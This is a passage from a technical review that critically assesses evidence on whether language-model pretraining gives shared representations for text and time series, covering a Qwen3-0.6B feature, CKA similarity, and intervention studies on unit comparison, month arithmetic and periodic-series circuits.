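The figures in the second row are inconsistent, because there can't be an average over the best 200 matches if random weights produced only 54 distinct ones. The true number must be at least 200, or about 10% of the passages, which makes the advantage of pretraining in coverage much smaller than the main text suggests. Pretraining still has an advantage in quality. Even over all 686 of its distinct matches, the pretrained model's average error was 0.639, well below the 0.971 for the random network's best 200.

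The third row is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether the researchers fitted a new map for random tokens or reused the one fitted on text. A reused map could easily fail on such unfamiliar input.

Pretraining evidently helps, but possibly just because it makes hidden states change more slowly. A trained language model has to track things that persist for many tokens, such as the topic or whether the passage is in the middle of a list. A random network isn't trained to do this, and its hidden states probably change about as abruptly as the tokens do. Since many real series change slowly, slowly changing hidden states would match them better regardless of what the states represented. For example, when an article moves from prose to a list of award winners, the hidden states might shift along some direction and stay there. The decoded curve would then show a level shift,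 although no quantity in the text had changed. A stricter test would smooth the random network's output until it varied as slowly as the pretrained model's, then compare the two again.

### Forecasting from unrelated text

A match in shape is more interesting if it also holds for values that weren't used to find it. Roger and colleagues took 500 real series of 512 steps and used only the first 256 steps of each to search among 10,000 projected Wikipedia passages. They then used the second half of the best-matching projection as the forecast. The average squared error was 1.91, compared with 2.27 for a baseline that repeats the last observed value. The retrieved forecast was better than the baseline for only 37% of the series, but for those its error was typically a quarter of the baseline's. In the most favourable case, where the series jumped to a new level, the forecast's error was 0.42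 and the baseline's was 11.7.

Repeating the last value is a weak baseline over 256 steps, because that value may be unusual. Forecasting the mean is the obvious alternative, but the paper doesn't report results for it. Its performance would depend on which part of each window the researchers used for z-scoring, which the paper also doesn't specify.

If the normalization used all 512 steps, as it did for the projections, the squared values average 1 over the whole window. A constant forecast of 0, the mean, then has an error of about 1 on the second half, unless second halves are generally more extreme than first halves. That error cannot exceed 2 for any series. The retrieved forecast's error of 1.91 would be nearly twice that of forecasting the mean, and close to the 2.00 expected from an unrelated series with the same mean and variance.

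Scaling by the full window would also leak information about the future. If the whole window averages 0 and its first half is low, its second half has to be high. The projections are z-scored over 512 steps too, so a projection that matches a low first half must also rise in the second. In the earlier example, the level shift becomes four values of −1 followed by four of +1:

| Forecast for the second half | Forecast value | Squared error |
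|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last value | −1 | 4 |
| Mean of the window | 0 | 1 |
| First half's average with its sign reversed | +1 | 0 |

The last rule requires no understanding of text or time series, yet it predicts the jump perfectly. Roger and colleagues attribute the method's large wins to trends and level shifts that the last value misses, which are the cases where the leak would help most. If they instead scaled each series using only its first half, the real series have no such leak, and we can't tell from the published numbers how well the mean would have done.

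### A head start in training

The training experiments compare Qwen3-0.6B with a randomly initialized network of the same design, both trained to forecast from binned input. Roger and colleagues varied how much of the network the training could change. One method was LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, here in the attention layers. Another trained only the input embeddings and the output layer and froze the 28 layers in between.

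The table shows the forecast error (CRPS) after 128 training steps.

| What training changes | Data transfer | One step ahead, pretrained / random | 64 steps ahead, pretrained / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 6.8 | 49.5 / 151.8 | 119.0 / 168.9 |
| LoRA | 5.2 | 20.1 / 154.5 | 137.2 / 171.4 |
| LoRA, input and output | 3.4 | 22.5 / 50.7 | 138.8 / 137.9 |
| Input and output only | 2.3 | 59.6 / 111.6 | 141.5 / 141.3 |

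The paper defines "data transfer" in two ways. In the caption of the figure with these values, it is the number of training steps a random network needs to reach a given level of error, divided by the number the pretrained one needs. In the appendix, it is the difference between the two amounts of data. If the pretrained model took 100 steps and the random one 680, the ratio would be 6.8 and the difference 580 steps. The published values only make sense as ratios. In each case, training could change every weight in the random network.

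Pretraining therefore gives a clear early advantage on one-step forecasts. On 64-step forecasts, two of the four methods show almost no advantage even this early.

Roger and colleagues trace the pretrained model's head start to gradients that align across series. The gradient for a series gives the direction to change the weights that reduces the error on that series fastest. If the gradients for two series point the same way, a training step that helps with one also helps with the other. They computed gradients for 32 series and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. The gradients were aligned from the first step in the pretrained model, but in the random network the similarity stayed near zero until between steps 64 and 256, which is also when its error began to fall.

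This explains the head start quite well, but it doesn't establish that the pretrained weights contain patterns found in time series. The paper acknowledges that it does not fully separate the geometry of the hidden states from the statistics of the starting weights, such as their sizes. One way to separate them would be to shuffle the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys what the model learned. If a shuffled network also had aligned gradients from the start, what the model learned from language would explain little of the alignment.

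The head start was also gone by step 4,096, when the pretrained and random versions had similar errors with all four methods. According to the appendix, pretraining serves to "accelerate optimization rather than alter the final solution". One of the methods trains only the input and output. If the layers in between stayed frozen in the random version too, as the description implies, then that version reached a similar error without any training of those layers.

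### Similar results from different starting points

The hidden states of the two networks developed differently along the way. Roger and colleagues tracked this with effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions along which the hidden states vary. They divided the variance $\lambda_i$ along each principal direction by the total to get shares $p_i$, and computed

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

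If the variance is spread equally over five directions, the effective rank is 5. On time series, the random network's effective rank fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps. The pretrained network's fell from about 50 to 27. Its early and late layers lost rank, while the middle layers, roughly 8 to 17, gained some. On text, the pretrained network's effective rank fell from about 165 to 25 as the network lost its ability to predict words.

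They interpret the gain in the middle layers as the model reusing mechanisms it had learned from language. This is plausible, but a rank is only a count, so it would also rise if finetuning had added new distinctions that don't help with text.

The two trained networks ended up with similar representations, although they developed differently. The researchers gave both networks five artificial series (a sine wave, a square wave, a sawtooth, a sum of two waves, and a trend with an oscillation) and used CKA to compare their layer 13 hidden states. The scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.988.

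CKA compares two tables of similarities. For each network, subtract the average hidden state, then take the inner product of every pair of hidden states. This gives a table $K$ for one network and a table $L$ for the other, with one row and one column for each position in the series. In its common linear form, CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

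Rotating or uniformly scaling one network's hidden states doesn't change its centered kernel alignment (CKA) score with another network, so CKA can compare networks whose individual dimensions don't correspond.

High CKA scores are easy to get on simple inputs. If each network used only one dimension, CKA would be the squared correlation between their activations. In that case, a network that tracked the current value and one that only counted time steps would score 0.76 on the level shift in the earlier example, because that series has a correlation of 0.87 with a steady trend. The paper gives no baseline, such as the score between either trained network and an untrained one. CKA also gives most weight to the directions with the most variance, so two networks can score highly and still differ in many features with less variance.

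Still, the similar final errors and the high CKA scores weaken the case that language supplied the structure. The random network was never trained on text, so whatever it has in common with the finetuned Qwen3-0.6B at the end must come from the time series, the training objective or the architecture, and those could have produced the same structure in the finetuned model too. Roger and colleagues can reply that two networks may reach the same structure by different means, with one reusing what the other has to learn. Their rank measurements and the early advantage support that reply. But it makes language a shortcut to a structure that a network can learn without it, which is a weaker claim than the one in their abstract, that language pretraining "builds the manifold". These CKA scores also compare only representations of time series with each other, not representations of text with those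 of time series.

### The dispute over language pretraining

Other researchers doubt that pretraining on text gives models a useful head start on time series. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) tested simpler versions of forecasting systems built around a language model. The simpler versions did as well as the originals or better, and needed far less computation. The survey *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods* (2025) presents as a common finding that randomly initialized models often match those pretrained on text.

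Qiu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of LLMs in Time Series Forecasting*, count Zhang, Feng and Li's *From Text to Time?* (2025) among the studies in which removing the language model did little harm. They argue that these studies tested too narrowly, because Tan and colleagues used small datasets and only the first layers of the language model, and Zhang and colleagues mostly tested on data from the same sources as the training data.

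In *Random Initialization Can't Catch Up*, Riachi, Rasul and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that text pretraining has a lasting benefit. They trained T5, an older Google language model, on a large collection of time series, starting either from its text-trained weights or from random ones. The random versions stopped improving early, while the pretrained ones kept improving until the end of training. This held for three model sizes and three ways of turning values into tokens. If this result is right, no amount of extra time-series data would close the gap.

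Three researchers worked on both this study and the Qwen3-0.6B study, in which the gap did close. The two studies differ in the model, the data and the training procedure, and nobody has worked out which difference matters. The larger random T5 networks did worse than the smaller ones, which suggests that they were hard to train, not just that they lacked knowledge from language. But Riachi and colleagues tried a range of learning rates and other settings on the middle-sized model, and the pretrained version did better under most of them.

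Better language skills did not lead to better forecasts either. A version of T5 further trained to follow instructions did worse than a randomly initialized model for the first 6 million time-series tokens, and it never caught up with plain T5. Riachi and colleagues also raise the possibility that language has no special connection with time series, and that a pretrained model does better just because it has had more training.

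Qiu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using GPT-2 as the language model and 55 training datasets. They tested on ten of these and on seven datasets that were new to the model. The language model stayed frozen in one design and was trained along with the other components in the other. They then replaced its weights with random ones or removed it. The table shows the number of datasets on which the pretrained version had the lower squared error.

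| Pretrained GPT-2 compared with | Frozen | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, familiar datasets | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Random weights, new datasets | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| No language model, familiar datasets | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| No language model, new datasets | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

The pretrained model's advantage over frozen random weights on every dataset is the least informative result here, because a frozen random network scrambles the input and can't learn to do anything else. On 15 of the 17 datasets, it did worse than using no language model at all. The comparison with trained random weights is fairer, and the pretrained model did better on 12 of the 17 datasets. The margins vary a lot. The pretrained model's error was 27% lower on wind data but 9% higher on the traffic dataset PEMS.

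One of their findings is particularly relevant to level shifts. Pretraining helped most on series with strong "shifting", their term for a distribution of values that changes over time, and they found the same on artificial series in which they controlled the amount of shifting. They also trained a router to send each segment of a series either through GPT-2 or around it. When GPT-2 had pretrained weights, the router used it more for series with strong shifting. A model would behave this way if it had a ready-made feature for changes in level, but also if it had only learned from text to give recent input more weight when conditions change.

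GPT-2 also received a written prompt with the dataset's name, some background, and statistics of the observed window. Leaving out the prompt made the forecasts worse, especially on new datasets. Some of the advantage of pretraining may therefore come from understanding the prompt rather than from processing numbers with features learned from text.

Even when prompts improve forecasts, the text may not be the cause. In *Semantics or Structure?*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) examined three other forecasting systems that take both text and numbers. Replacing the text with an empty string, text about another subject, or even the true future values changed the average error by less than 0.5%. In two of the systems, switching off the text had also switched off a column of numbers containing a simple forecast based on past values. That column accounted for the gain that earlier work had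 credited to text. The prompts in Qiu and colleagues' study contain statistics as well as words, so it would be useful to test the effect of changing the words while keeping the statistics.

None of this settles whether text and time series share features. A pretrained model could forecast better because its attention heads are already good at finding earlier stretches of input that resemble the current one.

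### Do separately trained models converge?

The idea that text and time series might have a common structure draws on a much broader claim. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. Their main evidence is that as vision and language models grow, they become more alike in which items they represent as similar. If a vision model places photographs of two beaches close together, a language model tends to do the same with the captions. Roger and colleagues cite the hypothesis as part of their motivation.

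The evidence depends on how one measures agreement. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only when similarity is measured by the overlap between lists of nearest neighbours. Part of the reported alignment may also be chance correlation, which becomes more likely as the space of possible correlations expands, according to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a critique discussed in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026).

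In *Time Series, Vision, and Language*, Yashwante and Yu (2026) report a result that appears to directly contradict the hypothesis. They ran sets of three items (a time series, a plot of it, and a caption describing it) through separately trained models. The vectors for the three versions of the same series were nearly orthogonal (at right angles to one another).

This near-orthogonality between models is compatible with the Platonic hypothesis, which is about distances within each model. Two separately trained models have no common coordinate system, so dimension 5 in one does not correspond to dimension 5 in the other. Yashwante and Yu note in an appendix that comparing models coordinate by coordinate is ill-defined. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, the angle between two random vectors is typically within 2° of a right angle. Randomly rotating a copy of a model's hidden states therefore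 makes them nearly orthogonal to the originals, but leaves the distances between them unchanged, and the CKA between the two sets is exactly 1.

In their next experiment, which is more informative, they kept the models frozen and trained small networks on top of them to bring the vectors for matching items together and push those for non-matching items apart. They did this for 34 combinations of models. The table gives averages over four of those combinations, on series the small networks had not been trained on.

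| Pair | Similarity of matching items minus that of mismatched ones | Misfit after the best rotation (0 is perfect) | Shared nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series and plots | 0.72 | 0.47 | 13% |
| Plots and captions | 0.64 | 0.60 | 11% |
| Series and captions | 0.57 | 0.74 | 8% |

Time series and captions were the hardest pair to align, even though the captions directly described trends and other visible patterns. The text models included a close relative of Qwen3-0.6B, and the time-series models included Chronos and MOMENT. Shortening the captions to a few phrases weakened the alignment, but making them twice as informative did not improve it. Alignment was even weaker between heart recordings and doctors' reports, which give a diagnosis rather than describe the curve. However, larger models improved alignment most for series and captions, so the gap might narrow with scale.

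The low overlap in neighbours matters most for a feature like 1712. A series with a level shift should have other series with level shifts as neighbours, and its caption should be close to other captions that report one. But on average, only 8% of a series' nearest neighbours were also neighbours of its caption, even after training designed to align series with captions. Separately trained models may differ more than two kinds of input to a single model do. Roger and colleagues could have made the same comparison within Qwen3-0.6B, using captions and the series they describe. Their projection experiment is no substitute for this, because the Wikipedia passages were unrelated to the series that the map matched them to.

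## Changing the model's internals: units, addition and periodic patterns

Probes and similarity scores describe a model's hidden states. To find out whether the model uses what they describe, researchers have to change the model's internals and measure the effect on its output. Besides ablation and steering, they often use patching, which means copying part of a hidden state from a run on one prompt and inserting it during a run on another. Because the copied values come from an ordinary input, patching is less likely than steering to put the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

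Three intervention studies from 2026 come close to the claims about feature 1712. One covers measurements in different units, one covers addition, and one covers periodic series. Only the last compares text with time series, and its evidence is the weakest of the three.

### Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?

A language model with a general code for the size of measured things should represent 110 cm and 1.2 m as nearly the same length. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues asked seven models which of two such quantities was larger. Five were larger relatives of Qwen3-0.6B, and two were versions of Olmo 3.

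They measured how close each comparison was with what they call the quantity margin. For numerals $r_1$ and $r_2$ with units of size $s_1$ and $s_2$, it is

$$\text{margin} = (\log_{10} r_1 - \log_{10} r_2) + (\log_{10} s_1 - \log_{10} s_2)$$

The first quantity is larger if the margin is positive. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with unit sizes in metres, the numerals contribute 2.04 − 0.08 = 1.96 and the units contribute −2 − 0 = −2. The margin is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

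| Comparison | Numeral difference | Unit difference | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km or 3 cm | 0.82 | 5 | 5.82 |
| 3 km or 20 cm | −0.82 | 5 | 4.18 |
| 110 cm or 1.2 m | 1.96 | −2 | −0.04 |
| 60 cm or 50 cm | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

The models did well when the margin was large and much worse when it was close to zero. This happened with lengths and masses, in metric and imperial units, and whether the prompt used "cm" or "centimeter".

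The researchers then looked for a simple rule that would predict a model's preference, including its mistakes. They measured the preference as the average log-probability per token of answering with the first quantity, minus that of answering with the second. They fitted regressions, which they call surrogate models, to predict this difference from different properties of the question. The table shows the $R^2$ of some surrogates for Qwen3-4B on new comparisons. "Close" comparisons have a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, so the larger quantity is less than 1.6 times the smaller.

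| What the surrogate receives | Metric lengths, all | Metric lengths, close | Metric and imperial lengths, close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which numeral and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 | −0.060 |
| Whether each difference exceeds certain thresholds | 0.836 | 0.749 | 0.303 |
| Exact numeral and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 | −0.074 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 | −0.057 |

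For close comparisons of metric lengths, the first surrogate explains far more than the common scale (0.763 against 0.035), even though it receives only the direction of each difference. The model's errors are therefore systematic. Metric units of length differ by at least a factor of ten, so when two close quantities have different units, the one with the larger numeral always has the smaller unit. The numeral and the unit then favor opposite answers, and the model's preference depends mostly on which one it weights more heavily.

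The contrast between 0.763 and 0.035 is not quite a fair test of the common scale, however, because the first surrogate uses directions while the common-scale surrogate uses exact sizes. With exact sizes, even the numeral and unit differences score only 0.063. If a model computed both lengths perfectly and confidently chose the longer one, its preference would flip abruptly at a margin of zero, and a surrogate that can only rise steadily with the margin would miss the flip. The proper comparison is with a surrogate that uses only the direction of the margin, but the study's list of 34 surrogates doesn't include one.

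The drop in accuracy provides some of the missing evidence. The direction of the margin is the correct answer, and the models often get it wrong when the margin is near zero, so they evidently don't compare exact lengths.

Part of the 0.763 may also come from pairs with the same unit, such as 60 cm and 50 cm, where choosing the larger numeral is correct and requires no conversion. The published scores don't separate these pairs from pairs with different units.

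The last column of the table shows that direction alone is not always a good cue. A metre is only about 9% longer than a yard, so knowing that the metre is the larger unit doesn't help much in judging which quantity is longer. Thresholds do better in that column, and a surrogate with all the study's cues reaches 0.636.

Sasaki and colleagues then intervened on the model using distributed alignment search, which looks for the part of a hidden state that carries a chosen variable. The method rotates the hidden state and assigns a block of the rotated dimensions to each variable. It then adjusts the rotation until copying a block from one prompt to another changes the answer as changing the variable should.

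For example, the numeral difference could come from "110 cm or 1.2 m" (1.96) and the unit difference from "3 cm or 20 km" (−5). The researchers insert both blocks into the model's run on a third question. Since 1.96 − 5 is negative, the model should choose the second quantity. At the last token of the second unit, Qwen3-4B gave the predicted answer in 88% to 96% of cases, compared with 50% by chance, in the four layers for which the researchers list exact results.

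The search optimizes the rotation for this outcome, so the comparison with other variables is more informative than a high score. When the researchers assigned the blocks to the two lengths on a common scale, patching worked more often than chance, but in every layer they reported it worked less often than with the numeral and unit differences. This ranking held in the other models they tested, in all five sets of units, and with a second wording of the question.

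The interventions and the surrogates support somewhat different accounts. The predicted answer in the patching experiment comes from adding the exact differences, which is the correct rule for comparing quantities. The interventions therefore suggest that the model compares the numerals and the units separately and then combines the results, but they don't show that it reduces each difference to a direction or a threshold.

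On either account, the model doesn't need to work out how long 110 cm is before comparing it with 1.2 m. An exact shared scale for measurements would have given the models the right answers where they made most of their mistakes, so those mistakes count against one. A feature of these models that responds to measurements in many units is therefore unlikely to encode their exact physical size.

The model could still use a coarse shared scale. Over all metric lengths, the common scale explains 69% of the variation in the model's preference. A rough code that separates millimetres from kilometres could produce that figure. So could a model that only adds up cues, because the cues nearly always point to the longer quantity when the difference in length is large. The researchers acknowledge that their methods don't identify a unique mechanism.

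The task also limits what the study can show. In every prompt, the model has to make a comparison and answer immediately. A version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning did convert units in the examples the researchers show, turning 4.597 cm into 45.97 mm before comparing it with 46.431 mm. And when a passage gives only one quantity, such as the depth of a lake, the model might represent its size in a way that these comparison prompts don't reveal.

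### Six months after August

The evidence for reuse is much better for addition. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, so a natural guess was that the model moves six places around it.

To find the month six months after August, the model appears to treat August as 8, compute 8 + 6 = 14, and convert 14 into February. It does the same with weekdays and hours of the day, and it uses the same neurons for plain sums. These neurons are in the MLP of layer 18, the part of the layer that processes each position separately. At that layer, the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle of months or weekdays for the answer at the final token. The circle appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had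 done the addition. Finding a circle with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses it to calculate.

The circles involved in the sum are the base-10 number circles from the earlier probing studies. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company where the research took place, uses 6 + 8 as an example. Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles and dropping any full turns.

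| Period of the circle | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Sum of the angles | Angle of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 288° |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504° − 360° = 144° | 144° |

These three circles can't tell 14 from 4 or 24, so the model also needs the ones with longer periods.

The strongest evidence that months and numbers share this step comes from patching in both directions. The researchers used distributed alignment search on each task separately to find the part of the hidden state that represents the sum. They then copied that part from "6+8=" into a question about months, where it should produce February, the fourteenth month counting from January. For each of the three kinds of calendar and clock questions, the patch produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, the patch succeeded about as often as the unmodified model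 answers correctly.

In the other direction, they patched the hidden state from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, which should make the model output 14 (6 + 8). The model gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100, such as 114. It never answered with a month. It also distinguished sums of 9 from sums of 21, although both correspond to September. If the hidden state had already contained the name of the month, these two sums should have been indistinguishable.

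The same experiment helps explain some of the model's mistakes. Llama often gets questions like "what month is twenty months after October?" wrong. But when Feucht and colleagues patched from questions it had answered incorrectly, it output the correct sum (30 in the October example) 63% of the time. In those cases it had added correctly and failed only at turning the sum into a month.

To find the neurons responsible, the researchers looked for those in layer 18 that write strongly to the part of the hidden state that carries the sum. They found 28 for plain addition, about 0.2% of the MLP's neurons. They also found 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

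Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that MLP instead reduced it to 86%. The second ablation removed far more of the network but did far less harm, so the drop to 24% can't be a general consequence of damaging layer 18. Most of the additional errors in the second ablation were on sums of two large numbers, and the researchers suspect that they missed some neurons for the longest periods.

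The 28 neurons fall into groups, each of which handles one period. Two of them handle odd and even sums, and when the researchers switched off only those two, the model shifted probability from the right answer to its immediate neighbours. (One of the two happens to be neuron 1712 of its layer. It has no connection with feature 1712 of the Qwen3-0.6B crosscoder.)

### How much depends on the circles

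The evidence is weaker that the model uses these circles to add. The researchers trained probes for the circles on plain addition, then used the probes' directions to steer the answers to calendar questions. For "what is four months after March?", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. Moving the hidden state to the position of 6 on every relevant circle should change the answer to June. The steering shifted answers towards the intended targets in all the tasks, which is impressive because the probes had never been trained on months.

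However, the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than they are in the model's own hidden states. The experiment therefore shows that later layers can respond to a position on the circles, but not that they normally rely on it. In a footnote, Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The patching experiments don't have this problem because they keep the copied values at their natural size, but the copied part of the hidden state may contain more than the circles.

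A follow-up by some of the same researchers adds to the doubt. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B month questions with much larger sums, up to 96. They finetuned one copy of the model on the correct answers and another without any answers, rewarding it only for hidden states in which the two numbers to be added lay closer to perfect circles.

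| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Correct months |
|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% |
| Finetuned on the answers | 71.9% |
| Finetuned only to have tidier circles | 73.3% |
| Original, with tidier circles patched in from a finetuned copy | 37.3% |

Training for tidier circles worked as well as training on the answers, which suggests that the circles are closely connected with whatever the model uses. But patching the tidier circles into the original model raised its accuracy by only one percentage point, the same as patching a random part of the hidden state of equal size. Patching the 16 directions in which the original and finetuned models differed most recovered most of the improvement, so the training must have changed something besides the circles that matters.

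The patch may have failed partly because it came too late in the model's computation. Feucht and colleagues found that the two numbers lose most of their separate influence on the answer once the MLP in layer 18 has combined them. If Todd and colleagues inserted the tidier circles after that step, they would have corrected the inputs to a sum the model had already computed.

These doubts concern the code the model uses to add, and they don't weaken the evidence for shared neurons. The same few neurons contribute to sums written in digits and to questions about months, weekdays and clock times, and the model can use an intermediate result from one kind of question to finish answering another. This is the best evidence from interventions in this area that a model reuses one computation for inputs that look different. However, all the inputs are text, and all the questions ask for addition.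 The researchers didn't test questions such as "what month is four months before July?", they studied only one model, and they haven't explained how it turns a sum of 14 into February.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes similar reuse in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature was active when the model added a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. It was also active in text without an explicit sum, such as when the model had to predict a journal article's year from its volume number. The feature's label, like that of feature 1712, came from looking at the inputs on which the feature was active. But this label is much easier to check, because anyone can work out whether a passage requires adding a 6 and a 9. There is no comparable way to decide whether a paragraph about an amusement ride involves a "quantitative magnitude transition".

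### Periodic series and repetitive text

Roger and colleagues intervened on Qwen3-0.6B to find out which of its components matter for predicting periodic series, and whether the same components matter for text. They used the version in which finetuning had changed only the input embeddings and the output layer. Its 28 layers are identical to those of the original model, so they could switch off the same attention head or MLP, with the same weights, for both series and text. This avoids a weakness of the crosscoder study, in which the binned series and the text went through models with different weights.

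They generated 20 windows for each of nine kinds of artificial series. Five kinds were periodic (a sine wave, a square wave, a sawtooth, a trend with an oscillation, and a decaying sine wave). The other four were white noise, a constant, a straight trend and a random walk. They then set the output of each of the model's 448 attention heads and 28 MLPs to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the prediction loss rose in each of the 476 ablations.

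The MLP and attention head L1H4, both in layer 1 near the input, had the largest effects on periodic series. Removing them together did more harm than removing each separately would suggest.

| Components removed | Rise in loss, periodic series | Sum of the separate rises | Rise in loss, other series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-1 MLP | 5.75 | – | 2.31 |
| Head L1H4 | 4.50 | – | 0.69 |
| Both | 15.50 | 10.25 | 2.38 |
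| Both, and three heads in layers 20 to 23 | 18.55 | 17.50 | 3.00 |

On artificial series, removing the pair mainly affects periodic ones, raising the loss on them by 15.50 and on the others by only 2.38. Some of that difference comes from the choice of series, since white noise is unpredictable and the model had little accuracy on it to lose. Constant series, however, are as repetitive as a series can be. It would help to know how much worse the model became on them, but the published figure is an average over all four non-periodic kinds.

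The joint effect is 1.51 times the sum of the separate effects, and none of the other 27 pairs that the researchers tested exceeded 1.2. A joint effect larger than the sum is more typical of components that can partly replace each other than of components in a simple chain. If the MLP could work only with information from the head, removing either would stop the chain from working, and removing both would do little further harm. The researchers interpret the result as evidence that the head and the MLP form a circuit. The two might work together in a more complicated way than a simple chain, but the ratio doesn't establish that they do.

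Part of the 15.50 rise in loss may also reflect disruption to the later layers rather than the job the component normally does. If this loss is in nats, the unit the researchers use for text, a model that gave all 1,024 bins equal probability would have a loss of only 6.9. A rise of 15.50 would put the damaged model far above that, so it must be confidently predicting wrong values. Setting a component's output to zero can cause this by giving the later layers inputs unlike any they received in training.

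To test the effect on text, Roger and colleagues removed all five components in the last row of the table from the original model and ran it on 2,000 Wikipedia passages. The loss rose by 4.53 nats on average, which means the probability the model assigned to the correct next token typically fell to about 1/93 of what it had been.

Removing any single head raised the loss on text by at most 0.04 nats, and the researchers take the difference between this and the combined effect of 4.53 nats as confirmation that the components interact. But one of the five components is the layer-1 MLP, not a head. The separate effects of the four heads add up to at most 0.16 nats. The rest must come from the MLP, from interactions, or from both, and the researchers don't report the loss on text when they remove only the MLP. The MLP processes every token, and all later layers build on its output, so removing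 it could well ruin predictions on any text, repetitive or not.

Even among the ten least affected passages, the loss typically rose by between 1.5 and 2 nats, making the correct token roughly five to seven times less likely. An ablation that harms everything is weak evidence for a specific shared function. The researchers don't report a control that removes another four heads and an early MLP and raises the average loss on text by about as much. If that control harmed repetitive passages less than the original ablation did, and other passages more, the original five components would have some special connection with repetition.

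They describe the most affected passages, with rises of 8 to 9 nats, as mostly lists and repeated grammatical patterns, and the least affected as dense prose that doesn't repeat. Some excerpts fit this description, including one about renamed award categories and one about a game that sets a task for each stage, but others don't. One of the most affected passages reports that a footballer joined a club on loan, and another concerns a parody of a pop song. Two of the ten least affected passages are among the more repetitive excerpts in either group. Both list the offices of cardinals, separated by semicolons, and include the phrase "prefect of".

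The groups differ at least as clearly in subject. Most of the worst-hit passages are about sport, pop music, television and video games, while the least affected ones tend to be about church offices, scholarship and literature. The model may have been better at predicting the popular subjects before the ablation, and loss can rise more on a passage that was easy to predict than on one full of rare names and Latin abbreviations. Repetitive text is also easy to predict, so this difference in predictability would account for some of the pattern that the researchers attribute to repetition. Others could check this if the researchers published the loss on each passage before the ablation.

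Roger and colleagues acknowledge that the most affected passages don't all have an obvious repetitive pattern, and that they haven't determined whether the components handle periodicity specifically or sequences in general. On the published numbers, general damage to the model explains the loss on text at least as well as a shared function does. The components may also share a function broader than periodicity, such as finding earlier stretches of input that resemble the current one.

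These experiments also provide little evidence about jumps in level, because none of the nine kinds of series is built around one sudden jump to a new, lasting level. The square wave jumps but keeps returning to the level it just left. The straight trend and the random walk can end far from where they started, but only over many steps. The studies of units and addition used no time series. The ablations on text didn't target feature 1712 either, since it is in layer 10 and the five components that Roger and colleagues removed are in layers 1, 20, 21 and 23.

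## How to test whether a shared feature encodes a general concept

Existing tools can test whether feature 1712 detects a change in level in both prose and time series, and most of the tests need little compute because Qwen3-0.6B is small. Tests that only need new inputs should come first, since they could answer the question within days. If they show that the feature responds to numerals instead, researchers can reject the idea that it detects level changes without retraining a dictionary or running ablations.

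### Write down what each rival predicts

Researchers should write down their predictions before looking at any activations, because once they have named a feature, almost any pattern of activity will seem to fit the name. Several simpler explanations fit the published plots for feature 1712, but they predict different activations for other inputs. The series in this table are decimal strings.

| What the feature responds to | Lasting jump | Spike | Trend | Constant high value | Measurements, no change | Change, no numerals |
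|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change in level | active | inactive | inactive | inactive | inactive | active |
| Numerals | active | active | active | active | active | inactive |
| High values | active after the jump | active once | active near the end | active | active if the numbers are large | inactive |
| Large gaps between neighbouring values | active at the jump | active twice | inactive | inactive | possibly active | inactive |
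| Long runs of one value | active | active | inactive | active | inactive | inactive |
| Jumps in series and, for unrelated reasons, measurements in text | active | inactive | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |

The first and last rows differ only in the two columns for sentences, so an experiment that uses only series cannot distinguish them.

The predictions also have to specify when the feature is active. Qwen3-0.6B processes its input from left to right, so its hidden state at the 10 in 2, 2, 2, 10 is the same whether the series then stays at 10 or drops back to 2. No feature can distinguish a level shift from a spike at that point. A level-shift feature should stay active, or become more active, if the next few values remain high, and switch off if they don't.

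### Build inputs that separate the rivals

For decimal strings, the researcher can generate one random noise series and add a lasting jump, a spike, a trend or a constant to it, so that the four resulting series differ only in their pattern. Binned input needs more care because z-scoring uses the whole window, so later values affect earlier tokens. In the short examples at the beginning, the value 2 became token 409 before the lasting jump but token 473 before the spike. A feature's activation could therefore differ between the two series at the first value, before the jump or spike occurs. One remedy is to end every series with a tail that gives all the windows the same mean and standard deviation, and to ignore the feature's activations in the tail.

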